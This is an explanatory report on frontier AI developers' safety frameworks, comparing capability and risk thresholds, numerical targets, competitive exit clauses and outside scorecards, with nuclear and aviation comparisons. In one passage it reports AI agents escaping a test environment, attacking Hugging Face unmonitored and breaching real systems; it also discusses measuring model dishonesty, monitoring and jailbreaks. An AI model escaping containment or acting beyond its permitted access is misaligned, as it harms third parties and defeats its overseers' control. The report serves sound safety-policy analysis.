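# Measurable safety targets and common hazard categories for frontier AI developers' safety frameworks

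## What are frontier safety frameworks, and what is a measurable safety target?

A frontier safety framework is a document in which a developer of advanced artificial intelligence states which severe dangers it looks for in its models, how it tests for them, and what it will do when a model becomes dangerous enough. "Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Frontier developers are the companies that train these models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. California's Senate Bill 53 defines a frontier developer more precisely, as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025, reproduced in the policy archive AGORA).

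The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by an international group of experts, found that AI developers' frameworks typically set no explicit quantitative limit on risk, whereas other hazardous industries, such as aviation and nuclear power, use such limits. Developers instead use terms such as "severe" harm or "meaningful" assistance to an attacker, and each decides for itself how much harm or assistance qualifies.

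### What a framework contains

The December 2025 edition of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, compares the twelve frameworks that existed at the time. Most follow the same sequence. The developer first describes the routes by which a model could lead to catastrophe. The most common are help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research, which could speed up the development of more capable models. For each route, the developer names a capability threshold, a level of ability at which the model would need stronger protection. Its staff then test the model before release, and often also during training and after release, to see whether it has come near the threshold.

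If it has, the developer adds safeguards. Some protect the model's weights, the numerical parameters that a thief could copy and run elsewhere. Others limit what users can get out of the model, for example by training it to refuse certain requests or by restricting who has access. Finally, the framework sets rules for stopping when the safeguards are not good enough.

METR found deployment safeguards in all twelve companies' frameworks and protections for model weights in eleven, but capability thresholds in only nine. Nine had conditions for halting a release, and eight for halting development. Only seven committed to drawing out a model's full abilities during testing. A tester who doesn't try hard to do this will underestimate what the released model can do.

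### From voluntary policies to legal duties

METR proposed the idea in 2023, and the first company policy appeared that September. Meanwhile, the British government was asking developers to publish their policies before its AI safety summit opened on 1 November, as it explained in *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023). By the following summer, three companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, had detailed frameworks, which METR compared in the first edition of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024).

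A second summit, in Seoul, led more companies to adopt safety frameworks. On 21 May 2024 the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies, including firms from China and the United Arab Emirates, had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Four more joined later. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), reproduced by AGORA, commits each signatory to publish a framework and to set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". A signatory may develop and deploy a model further only if it judges that the remaining risk stays below those thresholds. If no safeguard can keep the risk below them, it must not develop or deploy the model "at all".

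The wording is strong, but the signatories kept wide discretion over what it means in practice. A threshold may rest on a model's capabilities, on estimates of risk, on safeguards, on the setting in which people use the model, or on "other relevant risk factors". Each company chooses its own thresholds, with input from "trusted actors" such as its home government, and explains how it chose them. The text has no common unit or common list of dangers, but it does say that it "should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached."

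The commitments were voluntary. Companies were to publish their frameworks by the next summit, in France in early 2025, but in December 2025 METR's index *Frontier AI Safety Policies* still listed six signatories without one, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI. However, the number of companies with a framework had more than doubled over the year, to at least twelve, according to the second update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025).

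By then legislators had begun to make the practice mandatory. California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026 according to the National Law Review's *California Enacts SB 53* (2025), requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and comply with it. In the European Union, developers who sign the code of practice under the AI Act commit to defining risk tiers that "are measurable". The approaching legal deadlines had some effect. Five leading developers published or updated fuller frameworks, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). Its assessors complained that these sometimes still lacked quantitative thresholds.

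### Hazard, harm and risk

Safety engineers use the words "hazard", "harm" and "risk" more strictly than most people do. Suppose that a model can find weaknesses in a hospital's computer network and write the code to exploit them. That ability is a hazard, which means a potential source of harm. The harm is the damage that results if someone uses the ability, such as patients dying because doctors cannot reach their records, or the money that the hospital spends on recovery. Risk is the likelihood of a harm combined with its severity. The model presents the same hazard whether it is confined to a laboratory or available on the open internet, but the risk is much greater on the open internet.

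Suppose that, with no AI model available, criminals in a certain region have a 2% chance each year of shutting down a hospital for a week. This is the baseline. If a developer releases a model without safeguards, the chance rises to 5%, which is the inherent risk. With refusal training and monitoring in place, the chance is 3%, which is the residual risk. The marginal risk is the amount the safeguarded model adds to the baseline, here one percentage point.

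That last figure depends on the baseline. If a second company releases a model that raises the chance from 3% to 3.2%, it can truthfully report a marginal risk of 0.2 points over what was already on the market. After ten such releases the region is back at 5%, though no company after the first has added more than 0.2 points. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) calls this a "boiling frog" dynamic. It finds that developers compare their models with different baselines: human performance, an earlier state of the world, the company's own previous model, or a competitor's. Two companies' statements of marginal risk are therefore comparable only if both name the same baseline.

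### Four kinds of target

A safety target is a stated, measurable condition that a developer must meet. It can apply at different points between the model and the damage, and the hospital case gives an example of each.

| Kind of target | Example |
|---|---|
| Limit on risk | The model adds no more than 0.1 percentage points to the yearly chance of a week-long hospital shutdown. |
| Limit on capability | Without extra safeguards, the developer releases no model that breaks into more than 10% of simulated hospital networks. |
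| Required safeguard performance | Filters stop at least 99% of a fixed set of requests for help with such an attack. |
| Required process | An outside team tests the model for twenty working days before release. |

The limit on risk is the only one of the four that refers to the harm people care about. It is also the hardest to check, because nobody can observe a probability of 0.1 percentage points, only estimate it. A developer can test capability and safeguards in a laboratory before release, but has to assume that the results carry over to actual hospitals. It is easy to check whether twenty days of testing took place, but the team may still have missed the flaw.

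The table leaves out computing power, although legislators use it to set thresholds. Training with more computation has tended to produce more capable models, so a threshold such as California's identifies models that deserve a closer look, but it is a poor way to limit danger. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a briefing from the developers' own industry body, points out that better algorithms may produce high-risk systems with less computation than previously thought necessary, while some very large models have only benign abilities.

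### What makes a target measurable

Unlike the capability limit in the table, a promise that a model will give attackers no "meaningful uplift" is open to interpretation. Uplift is the increase in a person's chance of causing harm that comes from using the model. Two honest people can read the same test results and disagree about whether the developer kept that promise. To settle beforehand what would count as keeping it, the developer has to state five things.

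A measurable safety target needs a quantity, in this example the model's success at breaking into networks, and a unit, the percentage of attempts that succeed. It also needs a measurement procedure that specifies the simulated networks, the tools the model may use, the time it has and the effort testers put into helping it. Without the procedure, the percentage means little, because a model that fails in ten minutes may succeed in ten hours. Finally, the target needs a limit, which here is 10%.

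The fifth, and the easiest to forget, is a stated confidence level. A model whose true success rate is 10% has about a 35% chance of failing all of ten independent attempts, so ten failures are weak evidence of a lower rate. It takes 29 straight failures to bring that chance below 5%. If a developer reports only that the model "did not succeed", without a confidence level, readers can't judge how much to believe the result.

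Some developers defend looser wording. Microsoft's framework, as quoted by METR, relies on qualitative thresholds because they "offer important flexibility" while assessment methods are still immature. This argument has some merit, since a precise limit on a badly chosen test could be worse than a vague limit on the right thing. But the flexibility also lets the company interpret its own thresholds after it has seen the results, with a launch pending.

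### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024), an influential paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, argues that risk thresholds are "more principled" than capability thresholds, but that capability thresholds are easier to evaluate reliably. Capability is only a proxy for risk, because the damage a capability does also depends on how many people want to misuse it, how skilled they are and how well society has prepared.

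Stating the risk itself, in deaths or dollars, lets a company hold different hazards to the same standard, whether the cause is a pathogen or a computer virus. Separately chosen capability thresholds may tolerate far more risk from one hazard than from another. Fixing the limit in advance also makes it harder for a company to see a risk estimate and then decide that it is acceptable. A risk limit leaves the developer free to find the cheapest or most effective safeguard, but a regulator then needs considerable expertise to check the result.

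The main objection is that nobody can yet estimate these risks well. There is little data from past incidents, so estimates rely on modelling and expert judgement. Companies know what their models can do, but governments know more about who might attack and where society is vulnerable, so neither has all the relevant knowledge. A company that must stay under a limit also has a reason to produce low estimates. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators verify the figures, or that companies have a separate group of assessors examine each stage of a possible attack. Another problem is deciding how much risk is acceptable, which involves putting a value on human lives. They reply that companies already make that decision implicitly every time they release a model.

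They conclude that developers should use both kinds of threshold. The company first sets a risk threshold. It then builds a risk model, which sets out the steps that lead from the AI model's abilities to the harm. For the hospital, the risk model would cover how many criminal groups are likely to try, how many of them could get access, how often the AI model would get them into the network, and how often the hospital would fail to recover in time. From this the company works out the success rate at which the risk would exceed the risk threshold, and the safeguards that would bring the risk back down. The company uses that success rate as its capability threshold and relies mainly on it for day-to-day decisions.

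This procedure records guesses such as the assumed number of attackers, so that others can dispute and change them, but it does not remove the uncertainty. A capability threshold derived from a bad risk estimate is a bad threshold, however exactly one can measure it, so Koessler and colleagues want risk estimates to inform the choice of threshold without determining it. Companies in 2024 mostly asked whether a capability could possibly cause a catastrophe, and paid less attention to how likely that was. Koessler and colleagues worried that this makes thresholds too strict. Thresholds can also become too lax, since a tolerable capability turns intolerable if the number of attackers grows.

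Who should choose the acceptable level is also disputed. The Frontier Model Forum calls for discussion among all the parties involved. Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025), in *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*, object to companies deciding alone what is "safe enough" when the public bears the risk, and want governments, academics and civil society to help set the thresholds. Koessler and her co-authors consider regulators the most legitimate choice but urge companies to start experimenting at once.

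Few seem to have taken the first step. Two years later, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) still described the companies' thresholds as ad hoc and thinly justified. With such thresholds, two developers can both report that a model is below their threshold for cyberattacks while accepting quite different chances that an attack disables a hospital.

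## What do developers' frameworks commit to now, and how far do they differ?

The safety frameworks that developers were using in late 2026 differ widely in age. Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026 and has amended it four times since. The current text, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), took effect on 8 July. OpenAI published the second version of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) in April 2025 and was still rating models on its scale in November 2026. The Google DeepMind thresholds compared below come from the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published frameworks in February 2025, around the time of the Paris summit, and xAI published a full version that August.

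### Revisions after the summer of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped the closed computing environment meant to contain them and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then found evidence that its own models had also breached real systems during tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

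OpenAI announced on 18 August that it would rewrite the Preparedness Framework. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons for urgency, the attack and early evidence that Astra, a then-unreleased model, might reach the highest level on OpenAI's cyber scale. OpenAI had paused part of its training for two weeks and was keeping its largest planned training run on hold. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* adds that nobody had been monitoring the model that escaped. OpenAI has since required a new form of monitoring for its most capable training runs, although this adds roughly 20% to the computing needed.

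Most frameworks concentrate on the decision to release a model, but this attack happened during a test. OpenAI's later practice covers more of a model's life. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), a model must now pass one safety review before it moves from research to employee use and another before public release. OpenAI also trains its frontier models without live access to the internet, and it held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. At each stage, staff ask whether the protections are "sufficient for the model's capabilities and access". This process is stricter than before, but "sufficient" is as open to interpretation as "severe" was.

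Comparing companies is also harder because some now keep a second document for legal purposes. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May to show how its practices fit Californian and European rules, while keeping the Preparedness Framework as the foundation. Anthropic also deals with statutory definitions of catastrophe in separate compliance documents. According to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by the blogger thezvi, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that Anthropic's compliance document has no binding provisions on models used inside the company. A promise in the voluntary document may therefore be missing from the one that a regulator reads.

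### The thresholds side by side

The table lists the main thresholds of the three developers with the most detailed frameworks, with short quotations where the wording matters. The cyber entries follow *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, which separates capability thresholds from outcome thresholds, which concern the harm that would follow. The table applies the same distinction to the other two hazards. A "zero-day" is a software flaw still unknown to the software's maker.

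| Hazard and developer | Threshold | Type | Baseline | Number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber: Anthropic | None | None | None | None |
| Cyber: OpenAI, High | "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations" | Capability | None | None |
| Cyber: OpenAI, Critical | Builds "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" for many well-defended systems, without human help | Capability | None | None |
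| Cyber: Google DeepMind | Enough uplift to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale" | Outcome | No generative AI | None |
| Biological and chemical: Anthropic, known weapons | Can "significantly help" people with basic technical training to make and use them | Capability | None | None |
| Biological and chemical: Anthropic, new weapons | Can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" needed | Capability | Best AI models of 2023 | Severity only: comparable to COVID-19 or worse |
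| Biological and chemical: OpenAI, High | Gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat | Capability | Tools available in 2021 | None |
| Biological and chemical: Google DeepMind | Helps attackers of low or medium resources enough to add severe expected harm | Outcome | No generative AI | None |
| AI research: Anthropic | Could "fully substitute" for its research staff, or AI progress doubles in speed | Either | For speed: fastest sustained progress without much AI help | At most 5 times the cost; 2 times the speed |
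| AI research: OpenAI, Critical | Research fully automated, or a new model generation arrives in a fifth of the usual time | Either | Pace of 2024 | 5 times the speed |
| AI research: Google DeepMind | Automates the work of any Google team that improves AI, or speeds up AI progress substantially | Either | Historical pace | None |

OpenAI's High level for cyber and Google DeepMind's cyber threshold are meant to cover roughly the same danger, large-scale attacks on defended targets, but a model could meet the first without meeting the second. A model that can break into well-protected company networks by itself reaches OpenAI's High level. An assessor at Google DeepMind could accept the same test results and still argue that the extra harm falls short of "severe scale" because criminals have trouble turning break-ins into money.

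The baselines differ too. OpenAI measures help with biological weapons against the tools of 2021, Anthropic measures help with new weapons against the AI models of 2023, and several thresholds name no baseline. A model looks more dangerous compared with the tools of 2021, because the chatbots of 2023 could already explain a laboratory protocol. A fixed baseline year still avoids the "boiling frog" problem described earlier.

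The only numerical triggers in the table are in the rows on AI research. One likely reason is that a developer can observe the speed and cost of its own research, but for the other two hazards it would have to estimate what unknown attackers will do. Even so, Anthropic has revised its research threshold twice since February and says the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

The companies also differ widely on severity. OpenAI's framework defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Anthropic's threshold for new weapons refers to events at least comparable to COVID-19, which killed millions. Neither company states what probability of such an event would require it to act, so neither figure is a risk limit.

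Anthropic says it leaves much open because it "cannot presently give highly specific advance detail" on which tests will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, or which safeguards will then be needed. Its policy therefore asks developers to make "a strong argument" that a catastrophe is unlikely. The company concedes that developers may differ widely on what counts as a good argument, and says that third parties should ideally decide which arguments are adequate.

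The other companies' documents are even looser, with the partial exception of xAI's. In its 2025 framework, Amazon asks whether a model gives "material uplift" beyond publicly available research and tools. Microsoft uses qualitative descriptions to grade models from low to critical risk. Meta reserves its top level for a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. If two companies offer models with the same dangerous ability, each can cite the other's model to argue that its own does not uniquely enable such a scenario.

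### The few numerical targets

xAI's framework contains two of the rare numbers that apply to a model's behaviour. The first requires the model to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries, meaning requests for help with things such as biological weapons or cyberattacks. This is a proper measurable target in several respects: it has a quantity, a unit and a limit, and anyone with the same set of queries could repeat the test.

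The refusal rate measures how often the model answers, not how much the answers help. A model that refuses 96% of the queries passes, even if its answers to the other 4% include the one step that an amateur could not have worked out alone. The rate is also a poor measure of how well the model resists a persistent attacker. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, someone who tried twenty phrasings of a request would have a 64% chance of getting at least one answer. Real attempts are not independent, and a good monitoring system would notice the repeated tries, but a refusal rate for single queries captures neither fact. The result also depends on who wrote the queries, because crude requests are much easier to refuse than questions that look like ordinary coursework.

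xAI's second target is a dishonesty rate below 1 in 2 on MASK, a public benchmark. MASK's testers first ask a model neutrally about some matter to find out what it believes. They then put it under pressure to state something else, for example by casting it as a company spokesman with a scandal to hide, and count how often it contradicts its own earlier answer. xAI uses the result as an indicator of the risk of losing control over a model. The link is indirect at best. A model that lies when its instructions push it towards lying may be perfectly obedient, which is a different problem from a model that deceives its own developers to pursue some other aim. The limit is also lenient, since a model may lie in 49% of the cases and pass.

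These weaknesses are more a reason to set better numbers than to avoid numbers. Outsiders can criticise xAI's 1-in-20 limit this way only because xAI stated it, whereas nobody can work out how many dangerous answers a safeguard lets through if it is described only as "sufficient".

Anthropic's experience shows why companies are still wary of specific commitments. The first version of its policy, in September 2023, was more specific than any since. It required the company to test its models every three months, to use 1% of the computing power used in training to draw out dangerous abilities, and to keep a safety margin that covered a sixfold increase in effective computing power. On a web page that it still maintains, Anthropic (2026) listed several lapses from the policy's first year. One round of tests finished three days late. Tests in one area were not designed to establish the sixfold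 margin, and some lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed little risk. In October 2024 it dropped the 1% rule and the sixfold margin and allowed itself six months between tests.

The company had reasons for this. Its staff had been rushing tests to meet the deadline instead of improving them, and nobody knew how to predict what a model trained with six times the computing power would be able to do. A three-day delay is harmless in itself, but the episode shows why numerical commitments are useful. Because the old policy set a deadline, the company could tell it was late and had to explain why.

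The current policy still contains many numbers, but nearly all of them concern reporting. Anthropic commits to publishing a risk report every three to six months and sharing the unredacted version with at least 200 employees. It also sets dated goals for its own progress. In February 2026 it undertook to build, by 1 January 2027, an internal method of finding jailbreaks, which are ways of getting past a model's safeguards. The method had to do at least as well as all the outsiders in its "bug bounty" scheme, which rewards people for finding jailbreaks. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it met the goal on 6 October, after a comparison with bounties that ran from April to September. Unlike most safety commitments, the goal had both a baseline and a deadline. But it was a relative measure that set no limit on how many jailbreaks could remain, and Anthropic itself wrote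 the report that determined whether the goal was met.

### Risk ratings in words

Companies usually describe risk with adjectives when they don't give a number. Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend) as "very low" for Claude Opus 5 and "low" for its successor, Opus 5.5. Readers can tell from these ratings that the company thinks the risk rose, but not whether it rose by a tenth or tenfold.

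The longer documents behind such ratings explain more of the reasoning. The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) breaks its argument about misalignment into eight main claims. One is that a model is "very unlikely" to have severe misalignment that affects all of its behaviour and that the company has failed to notice. Another is that if such misalignment did exist, the company's protections would be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. This is much better than a single adjective, because a critic can dispute one claim without disputing the others.

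Readers who combine these claims can reach very different estimates of the risk. One reader might take "very unlikely" to mean a 1% chance that a hidden flaw exists, and "somewhat likely" to mean an 80% chance that the protections catch it. The chance that a flaw exists and gets past the protections is then 1% of 20%, or 0.2%. Another reader could just as reasonably take the same words to mean 5% and 60%, which gives 5% of 40%, or 2%. The two readers would agree with every line of the argument, yet their estimates would differ by a factor of ten. An engineer who had to keep the risk below 1% could not tell from the words alone whether the model passed.

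Anthropic has acknowledged the problem. On 10 February 2026, it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automated AI research, but said that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Outside review helps only partly. According to a heading in thezvi's post, METR questioned the method of one of Anthropic's risk reports but agreed that the risk was low. Two groups can call a risk low for different reasons, so their agreement would mean more if both had first defined "low".

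### GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview

Two models that appeared in April 2026 show the practical effect of these differences. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reached the High cyber level of the Preparedness Framework, and the company released it with the safeguards required at that level. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview did somewhat better than GPT-5.5 on the same cyber range, a simulated computer network that the model has to break into and take over step by step. But Anthropic had not set a cyber threshold, so Mythos Preview did not cross one.

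Anthropic deliberately left out cyberattacks when it rewrote its policy. Until February 2026, the policy mentioned attacks such as "discovering novel zero-day exploit chains" as a possible serious risk, but the company said that the right threshold and safeguards were "not clear at present". *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* observes that Anthropic still tests for cyber abilities but has not committed to adding safeguards when it finds them.

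In practice, Anthropic was the more cautious of the two. It did not release Mythos Preview to the general public, but gave access to a limited group of organisations through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could find and repair flaws in important software before attackers had similar tools. OpenAI, whose framework did have a cyber threshold, put its model on general sale.

A company without a threshold can evidently behave well, and a reader of the two firms' documents alone would have expected the opposite result. But Anthropic could have chosen differently without breaking its policy, so its customers and rivals could not have predicted the decision from the published text, and they can't infer what the company will do with its next model. Mythos Preview would also have crossed any common threshold low enough for GPT-5.5 to cross. A later section considers whether someone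 could calculate a common threshold from expected harm.

The gap widened over the rest of the year. In September OpenAI concluded that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that, with the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. In November OpenAI gave the same rating to GPT-6 Cyber, which it released only to a small group of vetted security customers. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that the model helped OpenAI's researchers develop working exploits for 948 flaws, 588 of them previously unknown, in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet. Neither Anthropic nor Google DeepMind has a level equivalent to Critical, so there is no agreed point at which a rival's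 model would have to face the same restrictions.

### What happens when a rival is less careful

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that keep the risk acceptable. Until February 2026, this commitment applied regardless of what other developers did. The current version has no such unconditional pledge. Its strictest safeguards are now recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" alone.

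Anthropic attributes the change to a collective action problem, because the total danger from AI depends on what all developers do. It argues that if one developer pauses to build safeguards while the others carry on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the developer that paused would lose its influence and its ability to do safety research on the best models. Anthropic says this has not happened yet but is likely enough to prepare for.

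Anthropic has replaced its old pledge with three commitments that depend on its competitors. If it has, or will soon have, a model that could automate AI research, and has clear evidence that no rival will soon catch up, it will delay as long as necessary to make a strong case that the risk of catastrophe is contained. This obligation ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all rivals with such models can make that case, it will match their overall level of safety or wait until it can. Finally, if a rival introduces a clearly better safeguard at a reasonable cost, Anthropic will make "a significant effort" to match it, though it might not delay a release to do so.

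Suppose Anthropic and two rivals are all within months of automating their research, and one of the rivals has hardly any safeguards. The first commitment does not apply because Anthropic has no clear lead, and the second does not apply because one rival is careless. The third requires effort but no delay. So none of the three commitments obliges Anthropic to stop in the situation that led it to change its policy. For cases they do not cover, Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" a pause.

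The policy does restrain Anthropic in other ways. The company promises to maintain or improve its present protections against biological and chemical misuse, whatever other developers do. If its case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that rivals are already creating the danger, its board and an oversight body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the risk report. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if the model adds little to the risk from other developers.

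Calvin counts the change among the signs that Anthropic has drifted from its founding purpose. According to thezvi, Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, replied by listing decisions that required sacrifices, including delaying Mythos and filtering biology requests very strictly. These are fair points about the company's conduct so far, but they do not replace the pledge, which was meant to bind Anthropic when holding back required a greater sacrifice than it wanted to make.

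OpenAI's framework has an exit similar to Anthropic's. It allows OpenAI to relax its requirements if another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the overall risk has changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and remain more protective than the other developer. Google DeepMind notes that its measures will protect society "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection". Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) warn in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that when several companies measure their risk against one another, their standards can fall together.

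The argument about competition is serious, because a pause by one company does little good if the others overtake it. But events in 2026 suggest that holding back alone for a short time is less damaging than it sounds. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks and later withheld a finished model, with no promise that its rivals would do the same, and it remained a leading developer. No company has tried a year-long pause, which would be a much harder test.

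It is unclear whether Anthropic's new clauses have been triggered yet. On 19 November the Financial Times reported that the company had activated part of its policy shortly before its stock market flotation, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026). Techkoll, a Swedish news site, labels the article as written by AI, so this needs confirmation. If the activated part is the threshold for automated research, the first two commitments would become relevant for the first time.

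### How outsiders score the frameworks

The most detailed assessment comes from SaferAI, a non-profit that studies how companies manage AI risk. In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues examined twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies risks, how it analyses them and sets limits, how it reduces them, and who is responsible. The researchers scored each company on every criterion, cited the passage they relied on, explained the score and suggested an improvement.

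The scores were low, with a median of 18%. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. A company that matched the best practice among the twelve on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median, so companies could improve a great deal by adopting one another's practices.

The companies could borrow least from one another on measurable targets. The imaginary company would score 75% for governance but only 39% for analysing risks and setting limits, because no company offers a good example to copy. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they will tolerate, and most scored close to zero on looking for dangers that nobody has yet thought of. The researchers criticise undefined words such as "severe" and the use of phrases such as "may consider" for decisions as important as pausing development.

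Percentage scores like this are less objective than they look. The study judges companies against a risk management framework that Siméon Campos of SaferAI and others proposed earlier in 2025, and Campos also co-wrote the study. SaferAI therefore helped design the standard, chose the weights and did the scoring. A company that rejects the comparison with nuclear power will also reject the score.

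The choice of weights has a modest effect on the overall score. The best achievable scores under the four headings are 47%, 39%, 54% and 75%. Their simple average is 54%, the same as the overall figure, which suggests that the headings count about equally. A reader who cares mainly about measurable limits could give half the weight to risk analysis (39%) and divide the rest equally, which would lower the imaginary best company's score to about 49%. The general verdict would not change, but a real company could gain as much by appointing a risk officer and an internal auditor as by stating a risk limit. The researchers published their reasons for every score, so readers can recalculate the totals with other weights.

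The study acknowledges a more basic limitation, which is that it graded what companies had written, and they may do more or less than that. It also recorded whether a commitment was present without judging how good it was. Such grades can go out of date quickly. Anthropic ranked first for a policy that it replaced two months later. The new version weakened the commitment to pause when safeguards fall short, which is one of SaferAI's criteria, but added regular risk reports, so the score could have risen or fallen.

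METR's comparison from the same year needs no weights because it only counts which elements each framework has. It also found that nine of the twelve frameworks state how often the company will test its models, and that all twelve contain some provision for accountability. These counts are easy to check, but they make the frameworks look better than SaferAI's scores do. METR credits a company for having a capability threshold, while SaferAI also assesses whether the threshold follows from a stated limit on risk, and companies score much lower on that criterion.

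The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index comes closer to grading conduct. Stelling and colleagues describe it as covering 33 indicators in six areas, of which the frameworks are only a part. A panel of experts assigns letter grades based on the evidence. In the December 2025 edition, no company scored above a C+. In the summer 2026 edition, the institute criticised the lack of quantitative thresholds. The institute is not neutral. It campaigns for limits on AI development, and in November 2026 it publicly condemned Anthropic for racing towards AI that can improve itself. That does not make its grades wrong, but a company can easily cite it to dismiss a bad grade.

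These scores are more reliable for judging whether a framework gives outsiders anything definite to check than for anticipating events. SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute used different methods but agree on whether frameworks do this. None of these exercises would have picked up the most important events of 2026 in advance. A reader could not have learned from a perfect score for written commitments that OpenAI had left a test model unmonitored in July, or predicted from a low score for the missing cyber threshold that Anthropic would withhold Mythos Preview in April.

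## How do other hazardous industries set numerical safety targets?

American nuclear regulators once relied on wording as open-ended as that in today's AI frameworks. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 required them to ensure "adequate protection" of the public and left them to decide what that meant. They tested designs against hypothetical accidents and insisted on several layers of defence, but did not state how much risk remained. They had no method for calculating it until 1975, when the Reactor Safety Study broke a reactor accident down into smaller events whose probabilities engineers could estimate.

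### Nuclear power: from public health to reactor parts

The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant made the question of numerical safety targets urgent. That year an advisory committee urged the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to consider numerical goals, but warned that engineering judgement would often be the main or only basis for a decision. According to the NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* (2025), the commission began a two-year evaluation of draft goals in 1983 and adopted the final goals in August 1986.

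Under the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's safety goals, a nuclear plant should add no significant risk to the life and health of the people around it. The commission expressed this as two numerical limits. For an average person within a mile of the plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents. For people within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should not exceed 0.1% of the risk from all other causes. Industry guidance for newer reactor types puts these limits at 1 in 2 million and 1 in 500,000 a year.

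Nobody can test whether a plant keeps a neighbour's risk of death to 1 in 2 million a year, so the commission's staff worked back from that limit to events inside the reactor. An accident usually kills people nearby only if it damages the core and radioactive material escapes before they can leave. The benchmark for core damage is 1 in 10,000 per year of operation. If the containment building holds in nine out of ten such accidents, a large release happens about once in 100,000 years, which matches the guideline the staff proposed in 1997 for large early releases. The average neighbour's risk stays within the limit as long as such a release kills no more than 5% of the people within a mile.

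Engineers can use these lower targets because pumps, valves and backup generators have test records. They calculate the probability of core damage from those records using a fault tree, a diagram of how small failures combine into a large one.

One of the original targets was unusable. In 1986 the commission proposed that a "large release" should happen less than once in a million years of operation, but it did not define the term. The staff later found that any definition would make the target several orders of magnitude stricter than the health goals it was supposed to serve, and they stopped trying to define it in 1993. AI developers could run into the same problem if they attach a probability to "severe" harm before defining it.

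The commission requires plants to comply with detailed regulations, and these goals help officials judge whether the regulations are strict enough. It doesn't license individual plants on the basis of the goals because it decided in 1990 that the calculations were too uncertain. The goals cover only deaths. Officials considered a goal for contaminated land or property damage after Chernobyl and again after Fukushima, but the commission never adopted one.

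The doubts about the calculations were well founded. Two plants in Tennessee, Watts Bar and Sequoyah, share a design and an owner, yet analysts first calculated that an accident was about 13 times as likely at Watts Bar. A recalculation cut the difference to a factor of two, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group critical of the industry's risk figures. A regulator that based licensing on the first figure would have treated two very similar reactors quite differently.

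### Aviation: from the accident record to a single fault

Aviation regulators based their target on past accident rates. Sofema Aviation Services (2024), a training company, restates the official reasoning. Airliners had suffered roughly one serious accident per million flight hours, and about 10% of these came from faults in the aircraft's own systems, such as its controls or electrics. System faults had therefore caused about one serious accident per 10 million flight hours, and regulators thought it reasonable to ask that new designs do no worse.

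A manufacturer could show that it had met this target only after analysing all the aircraft's systems together. Regulators therefore assumed, arbitrarily, that an aircraft has about a hundred potentially catastrophic failures. They divided the target equally among these failures, which limits each to one per billion flight hours, as the International Federation of Airworthiness explains.

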